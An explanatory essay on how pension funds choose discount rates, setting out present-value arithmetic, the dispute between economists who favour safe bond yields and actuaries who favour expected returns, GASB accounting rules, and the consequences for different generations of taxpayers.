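# How value judgements get buried in technical parameters delegated to AI systems: the case of pension discount rates

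## How a pension promise becomes a number today

A discount rate is the yearly percentage used to convert a future payment into an amount today. Pension funds need one because they promise money decades before they pay it out. A lower rate makes the same promises look more expensive and raises what employers and workers must pay in now, while a higher rate does the reverse. Economists and actuaries, the professionals who calculate the cost of pensions and insurance, have argued since at least the 2000s about which rate public pension funds should use. Whoever values a pension, whether a board of trustees, a consulting actuary or an AI system, still has to pick a rate, and people can easily mistake that choice for a technical detail.

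### The promise and who pays for it

In a defined benefit pension, the employer promises a yearly income in retirement, set by a formula. *The Liabilities and Risks of State-Sponsored Pension Plans* (Novy-Marx and Rauh, 2009) gives a typical example, in which a worker earns 2% of late-career salary for each year of service. Someone who leaves after 10 years with an average late-career salary of $40,000 has earned 0.02 × 10 × $40,000, or $8,000 a year from retirement age, plus any cost-of-living increases. In a defined contribution plan, such as a US 401(k), the employer doesn't promise a retirement income, and workers live on whatever they have built up in their individual accounts.

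Defined benefit pensions remain common mainly in government. In 2013, 78% of state and local government employees took part in one, compared with 16% of private sector employees, according to *Pension Plan Valuation* (2014), a study by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Federal law sets minimum funding rules for private plans but exempts state and local ones, partly on the presumption that governments can fall back on their power to tax.

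US public pension funds took in more than $10 trillion between 1995 and 2024, of which 59% came from investment earnings, 30% from employers and 12% from employees (the shares are rounded). These figures come from *State and Local Government Contributions to Statewide Pension Plans* (2026), a brief from NASRA, the association of state retirement administrators. NASRA describes the finances of any retirement plan with the equation C + I = B + E, meaning that contributions plus investment earnings must eventually equal benefits plus expenses. If investment earnings fall short and benefits stay as promised, contributions have to make up the difference. Novy-Marx and Rauh point out that a state must then raise taxes or cut other spending, unless it defaults on the pensions.

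As recently as the 1980s, some public pension plans were pay-as-you-go, with governments paying each year's pensions out of that year's revenue. A government can do this without choosing a discount rate. But if it wants to save for pensions while its employees are still working, it has to work out how much to set aside, which means putting a value today on payments due in 20, 40 or 60 years.

### One payment of $100,000

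The value today of a future payment is its present value. The formula is

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

where B is the payment, t the number of years until it falls due and r the discount rate. The reasoning is compound interest run backwards. A dollar that earns 7% a year grows to $1.07 after one year, to about $1.14 after two and to about $3.87 after twenty. To have $100,000 in twenty years, a fund that earns 7% therefore needs $100,000 / 3.87 today, or about $25,800. If it earns 4%, a dollar grows only to about $2.19, and the fund needs about $45,600.

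Suppose the fund sets aside the smaller sum and then earns only 4%. When the payment falls due, the fund holds about $56,600, and someone must cover the remaining $43,400. The table shows the same calculation for other discount rates, again assuming the fund earns 4%.

| Discount rate | Set aside today | Held after 20 years at 4% | Still to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $45,600 | $100,000 | $0 |
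| 5% | $37,700 | $82,600 | $17,400 |
| 6% | $31,200 | $68,300 | $31,700 |
| 7% | $25,800 | $56,600 | $43,400 |
| 8% | $21,500 | $47,000 | $53,000 |

A fund can also set aside too much. If it sets aside $45,600 and earns 7%, it ends up with about $176,600, which is $76,600 more than it owes. Whoever paid in at the start contributed more than the promise required.

The 7% rate is typical of US public plans, most of which discount at their assumed return, the yearly investment return they expect to earn. In a table of 253 state and local plans, Equable Institute (2026), a nonprofit that tracks public pensions, finds a median assumed return of exactly 7% and an average of 6.88%. The 4% rate is a cautious one, similar to what safe bonds pay in some years. The default-free rate, the yield on bonds that investors treat as certain to be repaid, such as US Treasury bonds, was higher in late 2026.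 FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows an average of 5.51% in October. At that rate, the $100,000 promise has a present value of about $34,200.

### Liability, funded ratio and contribution

A real fund owes monthly payments to thousands of people, some of whom will die early and some of whom will live to 100. Its actuaries estimate how much it will pay in each future year, discount each amount with the formula above and add up the results. The sum is the fund's liability, the present value of the pensions it has promised. According to GAO, the liability has two parts. One covers retirees and former employees who have a right to a later pension. The other covers current employees, and counts only the share of their expected pensions that corresponds to their service so far.

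The funded ratio is a fund's assets divided by its liability, and the unfunded liability is the amount by which the liability exceeds the assets. At a discount rate of 7%, the fund that has set aside $25,800 for its single promise is 100% funded and has no unfunded liability. At 4%, it is 57% funded and about $19,800 short, although its assets and the payment it owes are the same.

Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026) estimates that US state and local plans are 85.0% funded nationally, with an unfunded liability of $1.13 trillion. Those totals combine liabilities that plans have discounted at different rates, from 5.25% to 7.75% among plans still open to new members. Estimates also vary between organisations. For fiscal 2025, Equable Institute reports a funded ratio of 81.2%, while Munnell's *The Funded Status of Public Plans Keeps Improving* gives 77.7%, based on projections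 by the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College.

The discount rate also affects how much a government pays each year. The yearly contribution that actuaries recommend is the normal cost, which is the present value of the pension rights that employees earn that year, plus an instalment towards the unfunded liability. According to Equable Institute, public employers now pay a record 31.83% of payroll into pension funds. Only 9.42 points of that go towards new benefits, and the other 22.42 points (the parts are rounded) pay for past shortfalls.

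The single promise illustrates the second component. If the fund's trustees move from 7% to 4% the day after setting aside $25,800, they have a shortfall of $19,800. Paying it off over 20 years at 4% takes about $1,460 a year. Some plans have lowered their later payments by using a rolling period, in which the trustees restart the 20 years every year, much as a homeowner might keep refinancing a mortgage. About half of the $19,800 would then remain after 20 years of payments. NASRA lists this method among those that met the old accounting rules but left contributions too small to pay off the debt on schedule.

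### How far one point moves the liability

The discount rate matters more the further away a payment is, because the payment is discounted once for every year until it is due. In GAO's example, the present value of a $1,000 payment is 30% higher at a 4% discount rate than at 8% if it is due in 7 years, and 76% higher if it is due in 15 years.

Actuaries measure this sensitivity by duration, which is roughly the average number of years until the payments fall due, weighted by their present value. As a rule of thumb, when the discount rate falls by one percentage point, the liability rises by about as many per cent as the duration. *Discount Rate Sensitivities in Pension Plans* (Chandler, 2017) calculates durations from 126 valuation reports that pension plans filed with the regulator in British Columbia. The median was 12.9 for whole plans, 16.9 for the liability to people still at work and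 8.9 for pensions already in payment. A one-point cut in the rate therefore raises a typical plan's liability by about 13%, and the rise is larger for a plan with a young workforce than for one that mostly pays retirees.

The rule works only for small changes in the discount rate. Chandler's calculations show that liabilities become more sensitive as the rate falls, a property actuaries call convexity, so a straight-line estimate comes out too low. The $100,000 promise has a duration of 18.7 at 7%, so the rule predicts that a move from 7% to 4% would raise its present value by 56%. The actual increase is 77%.

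The *Annual Report 2025* (2025) of the Los Angeles Fire and Police Pension System (LAFPP) gives the system's funding position at three discount rates, as of 30 June 2025. At 7%, the rate the system uses, it has a surplus of $1.38 billion. At 6% the surplus becomes a shortfall of $2.58 billion, and at 8% it grows to $4.61 billion. Convexity is visible in these figures, since lowering the rate by one point worsens the position by $3.96 billion, while raising it by one point improves it by only $3.23 billion.

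Equable Institute's two national figures imply a total liability of about $7.5 trillion. The same arithmetic gives a rough national estimate, assuming US plans have about the same duration as the Canadian ones. Cutting every plan's discount rate by one percentage point would add nearly $1 trillion to the liability and almost double the reported shortfall, without changing anyone's pension.

### What kind of number is the rate?

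A parameter is a number or setting that a model needs before it can give an answer. In PV = B / (1 + r)^t, the parameters are the payment B, the discount rate r, and the number of years t until the payment is due. The promise itself specifies the payment and its date, at least when it is as simple as $100,000 in 20 years. Someone has to choose the discount rate separately, and people who agree about every detail of the promise can disagree about the rate.

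Some parameters, such as the life expectancy of a retired teacher, are matters of fact, even if they are hard to establish. Others depend on a value judgement, meaning a view about what matters, who should bear a cost or which error is worse. Evidence alone cannot settle these questions. The discount rate is hard to classify because people describe it in three different ways.

The discount rate can be a forecast. A rate of 7% then means that the fund expects its investments to earn 7% a year, and the promise costs $25,800 today if they do. Evidence can help test that forecast, though it may be mixed. The Equable Institute estimates that public plans earned an average of 8.69% a year over the last ten years, but that the average fund has less than a 50% chance of earning 7% a year over the next decade. Even if the forecast is right that a fund is as likely to earn less than 7% as more, the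 trustees still have to decide whether an even chance of a shortfall is acceptable.

The discount rate can also be taken from the bond market. *Measuring Public Pension Liabilities* (Angelo and Fiddler, 2018), written by two actuaries in defence of current public practice, explains how financial economists do this. They imagine a set of bonds that would make the same payments as the pension with the same risk of default, and use the yield at which those bonds trade. Since public pensions almost never go unpaid, the matching bonds are US Treasuries. If Treasuries yield 4%, a promise to pay $100,000 in 20 years is worth what a Treasury bond making that payment would cost today, about $45,600, whatever the fund invests in. Angelo and Fiddler caution that the usual name for this yield, the "risk-free" rate, refers only to the risk of default. A fund that discounts at the Treasury rate while holding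 shares can still lose money on the shares.

When the discount rate is a market yield, the present value of a pension promise changes as the yield moves. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) reports that the yield on 30-year Treasuries rose from 4.632% in late February 2026 to 5.664% in early October. Discounted at those yields, a promise of $100,000 due in 30 years would have had a present value of about $25,700 in February and $19,200 in October. A government that set its contributions by this measure alone would have paid about a quarter less for the same new pension promises in October than in February.

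The rate can also be a decision about who pays. Choosing 7% over 4% saves today's taxpayers and workers $19,800, but taxpayers, workers or retirees in 20 years may have to find $43,400. Choosing 4% means people contribute more now and may leave their successors a windfall. Equable Institute suspects that some boards choose rates with who pays in mind. It says the decision-makers at the 17 plans with assumed returns above 7.25% are taking a high risk of underperformance, using unsuitable assumptions to avoid recognising more debt, or both. But the rates alone don't establish a motive, since a board with a riskier portfolio may sincerely expect to earn more.

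Economists and actuaries disagree about which of these descriptions fits a public pension, and the valuation itself doesn't indicate which one does. One trustee may vote for a 7% discount rate because she believes the markets will return that much, and another because the city cannot afford a larger contribution this year. The actuary reports the same liability in either case.

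## Expected return or safe bond yield: the two sides of the pension dispute

Most financial economists would put today's cost of the $100,000 promise near $45,600, using a safe yield of 4%. An actuary who advises a US public plan would more often say $25,800, using an expected return of 7%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they assume different purposes for the number, and making this clear resolves part of their dispute.

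### The case for a safe bond yield

The economists' argument runs as follows.

1. What a future payment is worth today depends on its size, its date and the chance that it will not arrive.
2. State and local governments are almost certain to pay the pensions that their employees have already earned.
3. The right discount rate for those pensions is therefore the yield on bonds that are almost certain to pay, whatever the pension fund itself owns.

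Rauh (2017), in *Hidden Debt, Hidden Deficits*, imagines someone who borrows $100,000 interest-free, due in ten years. The borrower spends half on a trip around the world and puts the other $50,000 into shares and bonds, which have historically returned about 7.5% a year. The borrower then tells a mortgage lender that he has no net debt, since the $50,000 should double by the due date. Rauh considers this fraud when an individual does it, but points out that a government with $50,000 set aside for a $100,000 pension promise is allowed to describe it as fully funded.

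In another of his examples, an employer offers a worker $50,000 now in place of a $100,000 pension payment due in ten years. A worker who expects to be alive then, and who can earn only 2% on safe investments, would want about $82,000. The example shows what the promise is worth to the worker, not how much the employer has to set aside, and much of the actuaries' reply is based on this distinction.

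Some actuaries side with the economists. Bader and Gold (2004), in *The Case Against Stock in Public Pension Funds*, consider a government whose pension fund holds $1 million of shares and could swap them for $1 million of bonds that match its pension promises. The swap is an even trade at today's prices and leaves the promises unchanged. Yet a plan that discounts at its assumed return has to report a larger liability afterwards, because bonds have a lower expected return.

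Discounting pension liabilities at the expected return on assets can also influence how governments invest and borrow. Brown and Wilcox (2009), in *Discounting State and Local Pension Liabilities*, repeat an earlier remark by Wilcox that "plan sponsors can reduce their funding obligations by investing in riskier securities". They think the practice may also encourage governments to issue pension obligation bonds. A city might borrow at 5%, hand the money to a pension fund that assumes 8%, and treat the three-point difference as a gain before the fund has earned anything.

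### How certain the pensions are

The claim that governments are almost certain to pay rests on law and history. Most states protect public pensions in their constitutions, according to Brown and Wilcox, and eight do so explicitly, including Illinois, where benefits "shall not be diminished or impaired". Other states treat the pension as a contract. In Montana the contract begins on the day of hiring, but in Delaware it begins only when the pension vests, meaning that the employee has served long enough to keep it. Protection can be much weaker, as in Indiana, where an appeals court described pensions as "mere gratuities".

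Brown and Wilcox also look at governments in financial trouble. New York City failed to complete a $912 million sale of short-term notes in March 1975 and had cut 61,000 jobs by 1978, but it never reneged on pensions its workers had already earned. Orange County, California, went bankrupt in December 1994 after losing nearly $1.7 billion on investments, and also paid its pensions in full. Orange County is weaker evidence because its pension fund had a surplus.

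Other events have weakened the premise. Michigan's constitution has the same "diminished or impaired" language as Illinois's, yet Detroit cut its civilian retirees' pensions in the bankruptcy it entered in 2013. Colorado and Minnesota reduced cost-of-living increases for existing plan members around 2010. Rauh (2011), in *The Impact of Employee Pension Promises on State and Local Public Finance*, calculates that cutting these increases by one percentage point would lower state liabilities by 9 to 11%.

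The economists' case is strongest for pensions that employees have already earned. Novy-Marx and Rauh accept that a state can reduce the pensions its workers will earn in future, so they apply the safe rate only to what workers would be owed if they all left today. Accountants call this narrower measure the accumulated benefit obligation.

Someone who accepts the argument for a safe yield still has to choose a safe bond. Brown and Wilcox would like one that is fully taxable, almost certain to pay, not unusually easy to sell and no more popular in a crisis than at other times, but no such bond exists. Treasuries are exempt from state and local tax and investors rush to buy them in a panic, both of which push their yields down. Interest-rate swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange fixed for variable interest, avoid those problems but carry some credit risk. In 2005 the ten-year Treasury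 yield averaged about 4.3% and the ten-year swap rate about 4.7%, while state plans discounted at an average of 7.97%. The choice among safe yields therefore mattered far less than the choice between a safe yield and an expected return.

### From one promise to trillions

After their 2009 article, Novy-Marx and Rauh valued the pensions that workers in 116 state plans had earned by June 2009. Rauh's 2011 summary puts the liability at $3.20 trillion if pensions carry the same default risk as the states' own bonds, and at $4.43 trillion if they are safer and Treasury yields are the right discount rate. The plans held about $2 trillion in assets.

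The two figures, both from economists, differ by $1.23 trillion. In *Discounting Pension Liabilities*, Brown and Pennacchi explain that the appropriate rate depends on what is being measured. To find a pension's market value, one should allow for the risk that the state won't pay, just as investors pay less for a shaky company's bonds. To find out whether a fund has enough money, one should always use a default-free rate, even if the state might default.

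Suppose investors demand 6% from a state in poor financial health when safe bonds yield 4%. At 6%, the $100,000 promise is worth $31,200, which might be a fair price for a worker who wanted to sell the claim. But a fund with $31,200 couldn't buy enough safe bonds to pay the $100,000. If the state used 6% to judge its funding, the risk that it won't pay would make its pension fund look better funded. Novy-Marx and Rauh give the same warning about their lower figure.

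Rauh's 2017 study covered 649 state and local systems, which reported a combined shortfall of $1.378 trillion for fiscal 2015 at an average discount rate of 7.36%. Each plan has to disclose what its liability would be at a rate one point higher and one point lower, and Rauh used these disclosures to calculate an average duration of 11.2. He then discounted each plan's liability at the yield on Treasury bonds of matching duration, which averaged 2.77%, and the shortfall grew to $4.967 trillion. Excluding benefits that employees had not yet earned reduced it to $3.846 trillion.

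*State and Local Pension Funds 2022* (Giesecke and Rauh, 2024) and *Status and Trends of Unfunded Liabilities of State and Local Pension Funds* (Giesecke, 2025) repeat the exercise for later years.

| Fiscal year | Shortfall as plans reported it | Shortfall at Treasury yields | Calculation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.378 trillion | $3.846 trillion | Rauh |
| 2021 | $1.076 trillion | $6.501 trillion | Giesecke and Rauh |
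| 2022 | $1.572 trillion | $5.120 trillion | Giesecke and Rauh |
| 2023 | $1.638 trillion | $4.582 trillion | Giesecke |

Between fiscal 2021 and 2022 the two measures moved in opposite directions. The funds' investments lost 3.2%, so the plans reported a larger shortfall. But Treasury yields rose as the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates, and the shortfall calculated with those yields fell by nearly $1.4 trillion.

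Yields have risen further since then, from Giesecke's average market rate of 3.83% for fiscal 2023 to the 5.51% that 20-year Treasuries averaged in October 2026. Because the plans' liability has a duration of 11.3, cutting their average rate from 6.88% to 5.51% would add roughly 15%, or $1.2 trillion, to it. That would double the $1.13 trillion shortfall that Equable Institute estimates for 2026, whereas moving to Treasury yields in 2021 multiplied the reported shortfall by six. The two sides' premises haven't changed, but for now the disagreement involves much less money.

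### The case for the expected return

Actuaries who advise public plans usually begin with the yearly contribution, which has to cover the part of the pensions that the fund's earnings will not. Angelo and Fiddler call this the "expected cost" approach and contrast it with the economists' "market pricing". A government that intends to keep paying its pensions for decades doesn't plan to sell them, so it can plan its contributions without knowing their market price. It does need to know what the fund will earn, which depends on what the fund owns. In 2016, California's two largest funds, CalPERS and CalSTRS, were counting on investment earnings to pay two-thirds of future pensions, according to Capitol Weekly's *Dissident actuaries target pension debt*.

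Defenders of the expected return also value steady contributions. IPPFA (2016), an association of Illinois public pension funds, argues that returns in any one year are uncertain, and that using a long-term average keeps contributions roughly level. Giesecke and Rauh favour the market rate, but their figures also show the plans' own measure to be steadier. Between 2021 and 2022, the cost of newly earned pensions fell from 27.7% of payroll to 22.5% at Treasury yields, but only from 13.3% to 13.1% by the plans' own measure.

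Munnell (2016), in *Appropriate Discount Rate for Public Plans Is Not Simple*, argues that if a government contributes as though its fund will earn a riskless rate, but the fund holds shares, the funded ratio will tend to keep rising. Politicians will then either raise benefits or cut contributions for later generations. Munnell concludes that the expected return is "probably the least bad option" for setting contributions.

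Her prediction has some historical support, since plans that looked overfunded in the 1990s did increase benefits. But those plans looked overfunded partly because of high discount rates, and Munnell uses the same episode to argue that governments should publish a more cautious figure.

A further premise is that governments, unlike companies, don't go out of business and so can wait for bad markets to recover. Brown and Wilcox attribute this reasoning to the Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB), which writes the accounting rules for US state and local governments. They call it "foreign to most economists who have studied the issue".

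Time reduces the uncertainty about a fund's average return but increases the uncertainty about how much money it will have. Suppose a fund expects to earn 7% a year, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. (Between fiscal 2014 and 2022, the average public plan's yearly return ranged from −3.8% to 24.6%.) An ordinary run of bad luck, one standard deviation below the mean, would reduce its average return to 1.6% over five years but only to 4.3% over 20, because good and bad years partly cancel out. However, the lower return compounds for longer, so the unlucky fund would be 23% short of its expected assets after five years and 40% short after 20. A permanent government can survive that shortfall, but someone still has to cover it.

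In Rauh's 2011 summary, he and Novy-Marx estimate that the median outcome for the actual state funds, 15 years from September 2008, is a shortfall of $2.8 trillion. They put the chance that the funds' investment pattern would meet retirees' needs at under 5%. State accounting rules at the time gave a shortfall of $1 trillion.

### Which questions need which rate

Angelo and Fiddler argue that critics of public plans often conflate two disputes. One is over the type of rate, whether to use an expected return or a bond yield. The other is over its level, for instance whether a plan that uses an expected return of 7.5% should use 6.5%. Someone who says a plan should lower its rate might mean either, and the two claims need different evidence.

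Their main example is a 2017 report by the American Legislative Exchange Council, an association of mostly conservative state legislators. Its analysts discounted state pensions at 2.142%, a Treasury yield, and described this as a more realistic investment return. But the economists use that yield to price safe payments, not to predict what a fund full of shares will earn. Angelo and Fiddler note that actuarial standards already treat the purpose of a measurement as a primary factor in choosing the rate.

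Much of the dispute goes away once someone states the purpose. The table applies the illustrative rates used so far to the promise of $100,000 in 20 years.

| Question | Rate that answers it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much would it take today to secure the payment with safe bonds? | Default-free yield (4%) | $45,600 |
| What is the claim worth to a worker if investors doubt that the state will pay? | Yield that includes the doubt (6%) | $31,200 |
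| How much is enough if the fund earns what it expects? | Expected return (7%) | $25,800 |

Few people on either side would reject any row of the table. Rauh, for instance, writes in his 2017 study that it is a matter of public choice whether a government backs a ten-year promise with about $82,000 of bonds or with $50,000 in a riskier portfolio. He asks only that the government recognise that, if it takes the cheaper course, future taxpayers will have to pay if returns fall short. The table doesn't show which of these questions a government should ask when it publishes its accounts, sets its contributions or chooses its investments.

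### Are the expected returns too high?

The dispute over the level of expected returns is mostly about facts, and pension boards have moved a long way towards their critics' position. Equable Institute counts 230 major plans with assumed returns above 7% in June 2006, 56 of them above 8%. By June 2026 only 60 were above 7%, and none was at 8% or more. The average has fallen from 8.1% at the start of the Great Recession to 6.88%.

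The boards' recent returns have been better than many critics expected. In October 2016 Munnell called the average assumption of 7.6% too high and recommended 6%. Over roughly the next decade, public plans earned an average of 8.69% a year. Equable Institute also finds that the average return has beaten the average target for four years in a row, though Giesecke, who gives larger funds more weight, finds a return of about 5.7% in 2023 against a target of 6.86%.

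If yearly returns have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, a ten-year average will often miss the true long-run figure by nearly four points, so an average of 8.69% over one good decade is compatible with a true expected return of 6%. Years in which most plans fall short of their assumed return have also been common. Giesecke and Rauh report shortfalls at 98.7% of plans in fiscal 2015, 88.6% in 2016 and 88.9% in 2022. On the other hand, bond yields are now higher. Equable Institute calculates that an assumed return of 7.13% would be as far above Treasury yields as assumed returns were in the early 2000s, and the current average assumption is below that, so it is slightly more cautious by this standard.

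The economists' main argument, however, doesn't depend on returns being poor. Rauh's borrower might earn a lot on his shares, but he still owed $100,000 on the day he applied for the mortgage.

### How the accounting rule sets the rate

GASB has largely settled which rate plans must use in published accounts. Its older Statement 25 required plans to base the discount rate on the estimated long-term yield of their investments. Statement 67, for pension plans' accounts, and Statement 68, for their employers' accounts, replaced that approach from 2013 and 2014 but still base the rate mainly on the expected return.

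Under the newer rule, a plan projects its assets year by year, adding contributions and expected investment earnings and subtracting pension payments. It discounts every payment that the projected assets can cover at the expected return. If the projected assets run out, it discounts the remaining payments at the yield on high-quality municipal bonds, which state and local governments issue. It then reports a single blended rate.

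Suppose a plan owes $100,000 in 10 years and another $100,000 in 30 years. It expects to earn 7%, municipal bonds yield 4%, and its projected assets run out after the earlier payment. The earlier payment has a present value of $50,835 at 7%, and the later one $30,832 at 4%. The liability is therefore $81,667, equivalent to discounting both payments at about 5.2%. Discounting both at 7% would give $63,972.

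Most plans never have to use the municipal rate. Only 58 of the 649 systems in Rauh's 2017 study used a discount rate below their expected return, and they weren't necessarily the worst funded. Kentucky's plan for state employees in nonhazardous jobs was 19% funded but kept its 7.5% rate, because its projection assumed that employers would pay the full recommended contribution for the remaining 29 years of its repayment schedule. The state's teachers' plan was 42% funded and had the same expected return, but its projection assumed that employers would pay only what state law required. On that assumption its money would last until 2036, so it had to discount at 4.88%. Rauh takes this as evidence of how much discretion the rule leaves.

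GASB's rule covers what governments report, and plans may still use the expected return alone to set contributions. Munnell considers the case for a near-riskless rate "compelling" for financial reporting, but that is where GASB prescribes the expected return. Since 2023 a separate actuarial standard has required actuaries to disclose a second liability figure at a rate close to a market yield, but the headline number still comes from GASB's method.

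### The task force that broke up over its paper

The dispute has also divided the actuarial profession. In 2002 two of its main US bodies, the American Academy of Actuaries and the Society of Actuaries, created a joint Pension Finance Task Force to advance research on pension economics. For years such work was uncontroversial enough to appear under both names. *Pension Actuary's Guide to Financial Economics* (Enderle, Gold and colleagues, 2006) explained the theory to other actuaries on behalf of a joint task force, with the caution that it did not state how actuaries should practise.

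By 2016 Gold and three other members, Ed Bartholomew, David Pitts and Larry Pollack, had drafted a paper that went further. *Report Challenges Standard Actuarial Practices in Public Pensions*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, summarises its argument. The four distinguished a "budget liability", discounted at the expected return, from a "market liability", which reflects the chance that the sponsor will pay, and a "solvency liability", discounted at a risk-free rate. They wrote that the budget liability, which most public plans use, "has no economic meaning". Following Brown and Pennacchi, they recommended the market liability for financial reporting and the solvency liability for judging funding and setting contributions. They also advised plans to hold long-term bonds that match their pensions.

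On 1 August 2016 the presidents of the two bodies disbanded the task force. BenefitsPRO (2016) reports that they cited its "nebulous and confusing" leadership structure, and that several of the paper's authors accused the two organisations of censorship. The American Academy of Actuaries (2016) told its members at the end of August that the accusation "seriously misrepresents the facts" and described how it reviews proposed publications. In September the Society of Actuaries posted the paper on its website as a draft, with a note that it reflected neither body's position.

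The public statements don't settle whether the leadership structure or the paper's conclusions mattered more. Angelo, who chaired California's actuarial advisory panel at the time, supported the decision not to publish. He told Capitol Weekly that the paper relied on assertions and lacked the "science" to justify a change. He also objected that actuaries who favoured a risk-free rate had previously wanted to use it only for reporting the debt, but now seemed to want governments to use it for setting their annual contributions. In *How Should Financial Economics Principles Be Applied (Or Not Applied)*, Lowman (2017) likewise saw little new in such papers apart from their move into funding and investing.

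The two sides remain furthest apart on that move. The draft argued that investing in shares doesn't make pensions cheaper, because it only passes the cost of possible losses to future taxpayers. Munnell argues that shares will make pensions cheaper to fund if the future resembles the past, and that a government that contributes as though it held none will build up a surplus. Both sides agree that shares will probably earn more than bonds but might not. They disagree about whether the likely higher return justifies paying in less today.

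## What the rate decides between generations

A government that pays in less today because its fund will probably earn more is relying on later taxpayers to cover the shortfall if the fund earns less. Whether that is fair depends on what taxpayers at different times owe one another. Both sides of the pension dispute appeal to the same principle, which GASB, the accounting standards board, calls interperiod equity and writers on pensions often call intergenerational equity. It means that "taxpayers of today pay for the services that they receive" and don't pass the cost on to future taxpayers.

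The principle appears throughout the board's guidance. Under GASB's Statement 34, governments' annual reports are meant to show whether a year's revenues were enough to pay for that year's services. In *Why Governmental Accounting and Financial Reporting Is and Should Be Different*, GASB says that reports should help readers judge whether a government has shifted some of its costs to future taxpayers.

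### Paying for today's services

Pensions make this hard to judge because the service and the payment can be decades apart. A teacher who works in 2026 earns part of her pay that year as a pension she might start collecting in 2046. The people of 2026 get the teaching, so by GASB's principle they should also pay for the part of the pension she earns that year.

In an article reprinted by In the Public Interest (2016), a Society of Actuaries newsletter, Kent Smetters and Andrew Biggs argue that a high discount rate breaks the principle.

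1. The pension that a worker earns this year is part of the cost of this year's services, so this year's taxpayers owe all of it.
2. The government has guaranteed the pension and must pay it however its investments do.
3. A contribution calculated at the expected return has only about a 50% chance of being enough, even if the forecast of returns is accurate.
4. If it isn't enough, later taxpayers have to make up the difference, for services they never received.

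Smetters and Biggs would call a plan fully funded only if it could pay guaranteed pensions without charging future generations more. They point out that every plan would be fully funded if it could count its right to collect more from taxpayers or to cut pensions.

The third step assumes an accurate forecast. If the forecast is too high, the burden on later generations is larger and much more certain. Costrell (2018), in *The 80% Pension Funding Target, High Assumed Returns, and Generational Inequity*, measures it with a formula for the contribution that a plan needs every year once its funded ratio has settled down:

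c = n + (p − n)(1 − f)

Suppose the normal cost of a year's new pension rights is 18% of payroll, and the plan would cost 46% of payroll if it were pay-as-you-go. A fully funded plan then needs 18% a year, a plan with no assets needs 46%, and a plan that stays 75% funded needs 25%. In that last case, every generation pays 7% of payroll for its predecessors' pensions, and the debt is never cleared.

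Costrell finds that a plan whose assumed return is just one point above its true return ends up charging each generation more than half of the gap between n and p. With the figures above, that would be over 14% of payroll. His model leaves out market luck, so the whole burden comes from the mistaken forecast. Nobody in the pension dispute defends that outcome, and better evidence about returns would help prevent it, so the disagreement about values concerns cases where the forecast is right.

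### Can today's taxpayers pay too much?

In *Valuing Liabilities in State and Local Plans* (2010), Munnell, Kopcke and colleagues also start from the view that each generation should pay the full cost of the services it receives. They calculate that cutting the discount rate from 8% to 5% would raise employers' normal cost from about 7% of payroll to about 15%. Since payroll made up about 28% of state and local budgets, the extra cost would have been roughly 2% of those budgets, which they consider manageable.

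But a fund can set contributions using a safe rate and still hold shares. Munnell objects that the funded ratio would then keep rising until politicians gave the money away, which is also an argument about fairness. If the taxpayers of 2026 pay in $45,600 for the $100,000 promise and the fund earns 7%, the government has $76,600 left over in 2046. If it uses that money to cut contributions, the taxpayers of 2046 get a discount that the taxpayers of 2026 paid for. Munnell says this would create "serious equity issues".

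The money may go to workers instead. Munnell and colleagues describe how CalPERS reported assets equal to 128% of its liability in 1999. The California legislature then lowered the retirement age, raised the rate at which workers earned pensions and based those pensions on the final year's salary. At a riskless rate, CalPERS would have been 88% funded, and the legislature would have had no surplus to spend.

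Whether the taxpayers of 2026 overpaid depends on how one views the extra return on shares. If swapping safe bonds for shares is an even trade, as Bader and Gold argue, the taxpayers of 2026 paid the full price of the promise, and those of 2046 took a gamble that they won but could have lost.

Munnell and colleagues accept this for a government that dislikes risk as much as the average investor does. But a government is permanent and can tax, so it may bear risk more easily. Part of the extra return would then be a true gain, which they call a "surplus return". They suggest a plan could account for it by aiming for less than 100% funding.

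Whether to fund pensions in advance also depends on taxpayers' own finances. The economist Henning Bohn models taxpayers who are in debt and pay more to borrow than the pension fund earns. A household paying 9% on a car loan loses out if the government taxes it now to build up a fund that earns 7%. In that model the best policy is to hold no pension fund, though he finds reasons for some funding when default is possible.

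### Contributions now against contributions later

Some economists go further and question whether today's taxpayers should pay off old pension debt. Sheiner, an economist at the Brookings Institution, treats unfunded pensions as public debt, which a government can carry indefinitely if the debt doesn't grow faster than the government can support. In 2019, she, Jamie Lenney and Byron Lutz proposed that governments hold the debt steady relative to the economy.

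There is a fairness argument for this. The Californian teachers' fund, CalSTRS, plans to be fully funded by 2046. *Sins of the Past, Present, and Future* (Costrell and McGee, 2020) projects that the fund's contributions will be about 38% of payroll until then and 18% afterwards. Taxpayers and teachers before 2046 pay for their own pensions and for earlier shortfalls, while those who come later pay only for their own. Employers' pension contributions for US public schools have already risen from $547 per pupil in 2004 to $1,494 in 2020, after inflation.

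Costrell and McGee think the proposal overlooks risk. They simulated CalSTRS a million times with contributions fixed at 33% of payroll, the rate that would hold the debt steady if the fund earned exactly 6% every year. They let returns vary around an average of 6%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. The fund ran out of money within 30 years in 11% of the simulations and within 50 years in 35%. With an average return of 5%, it ran out within 50 years in 57%. Once the money is gone, contributions have to jump to the cost of paying pensions as they fall due, which Costrell and McGee estimate at 46% of payroll in the long run.

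They also tried fixed contributions of 36% and 40%. Paying more at the start reduces the chance that the fund runs out of money and improves the chance of reaching full funding, so the expected contribution later is lower. A government can choose how much to collect at the start, but it can't avoid the trade-off between contributions now and contributions later.

When the policy is to hold the debt steady, the discount rate has little effect on the contribution. Cutting the rate from 6% to 4% raises CalSTRS's measured debt from 4.3 to 7.6 times payroll, yet the contribution stays at about 33%, because the policy holds the debt at whatever level the valuation produces. Costrell and McGee conclude that risk passes between generations through the contribution itself. A low discount rate protects later taxpayers only if it leads to higher contributions now.

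They say economic analysis can't settle which contribution is best, because the answer depends on how society weighs costs at different dates. They propose to represent this with two parameters, a discount rate on future hardship and a measure of how willing society is to let the burden vary over time. In Costrell and McGee's later paper, *Toward an economic reformulation of public pension funding*, the case for saving in advance depends partly on policymakers' tolerance for "risk imposed on future generations".

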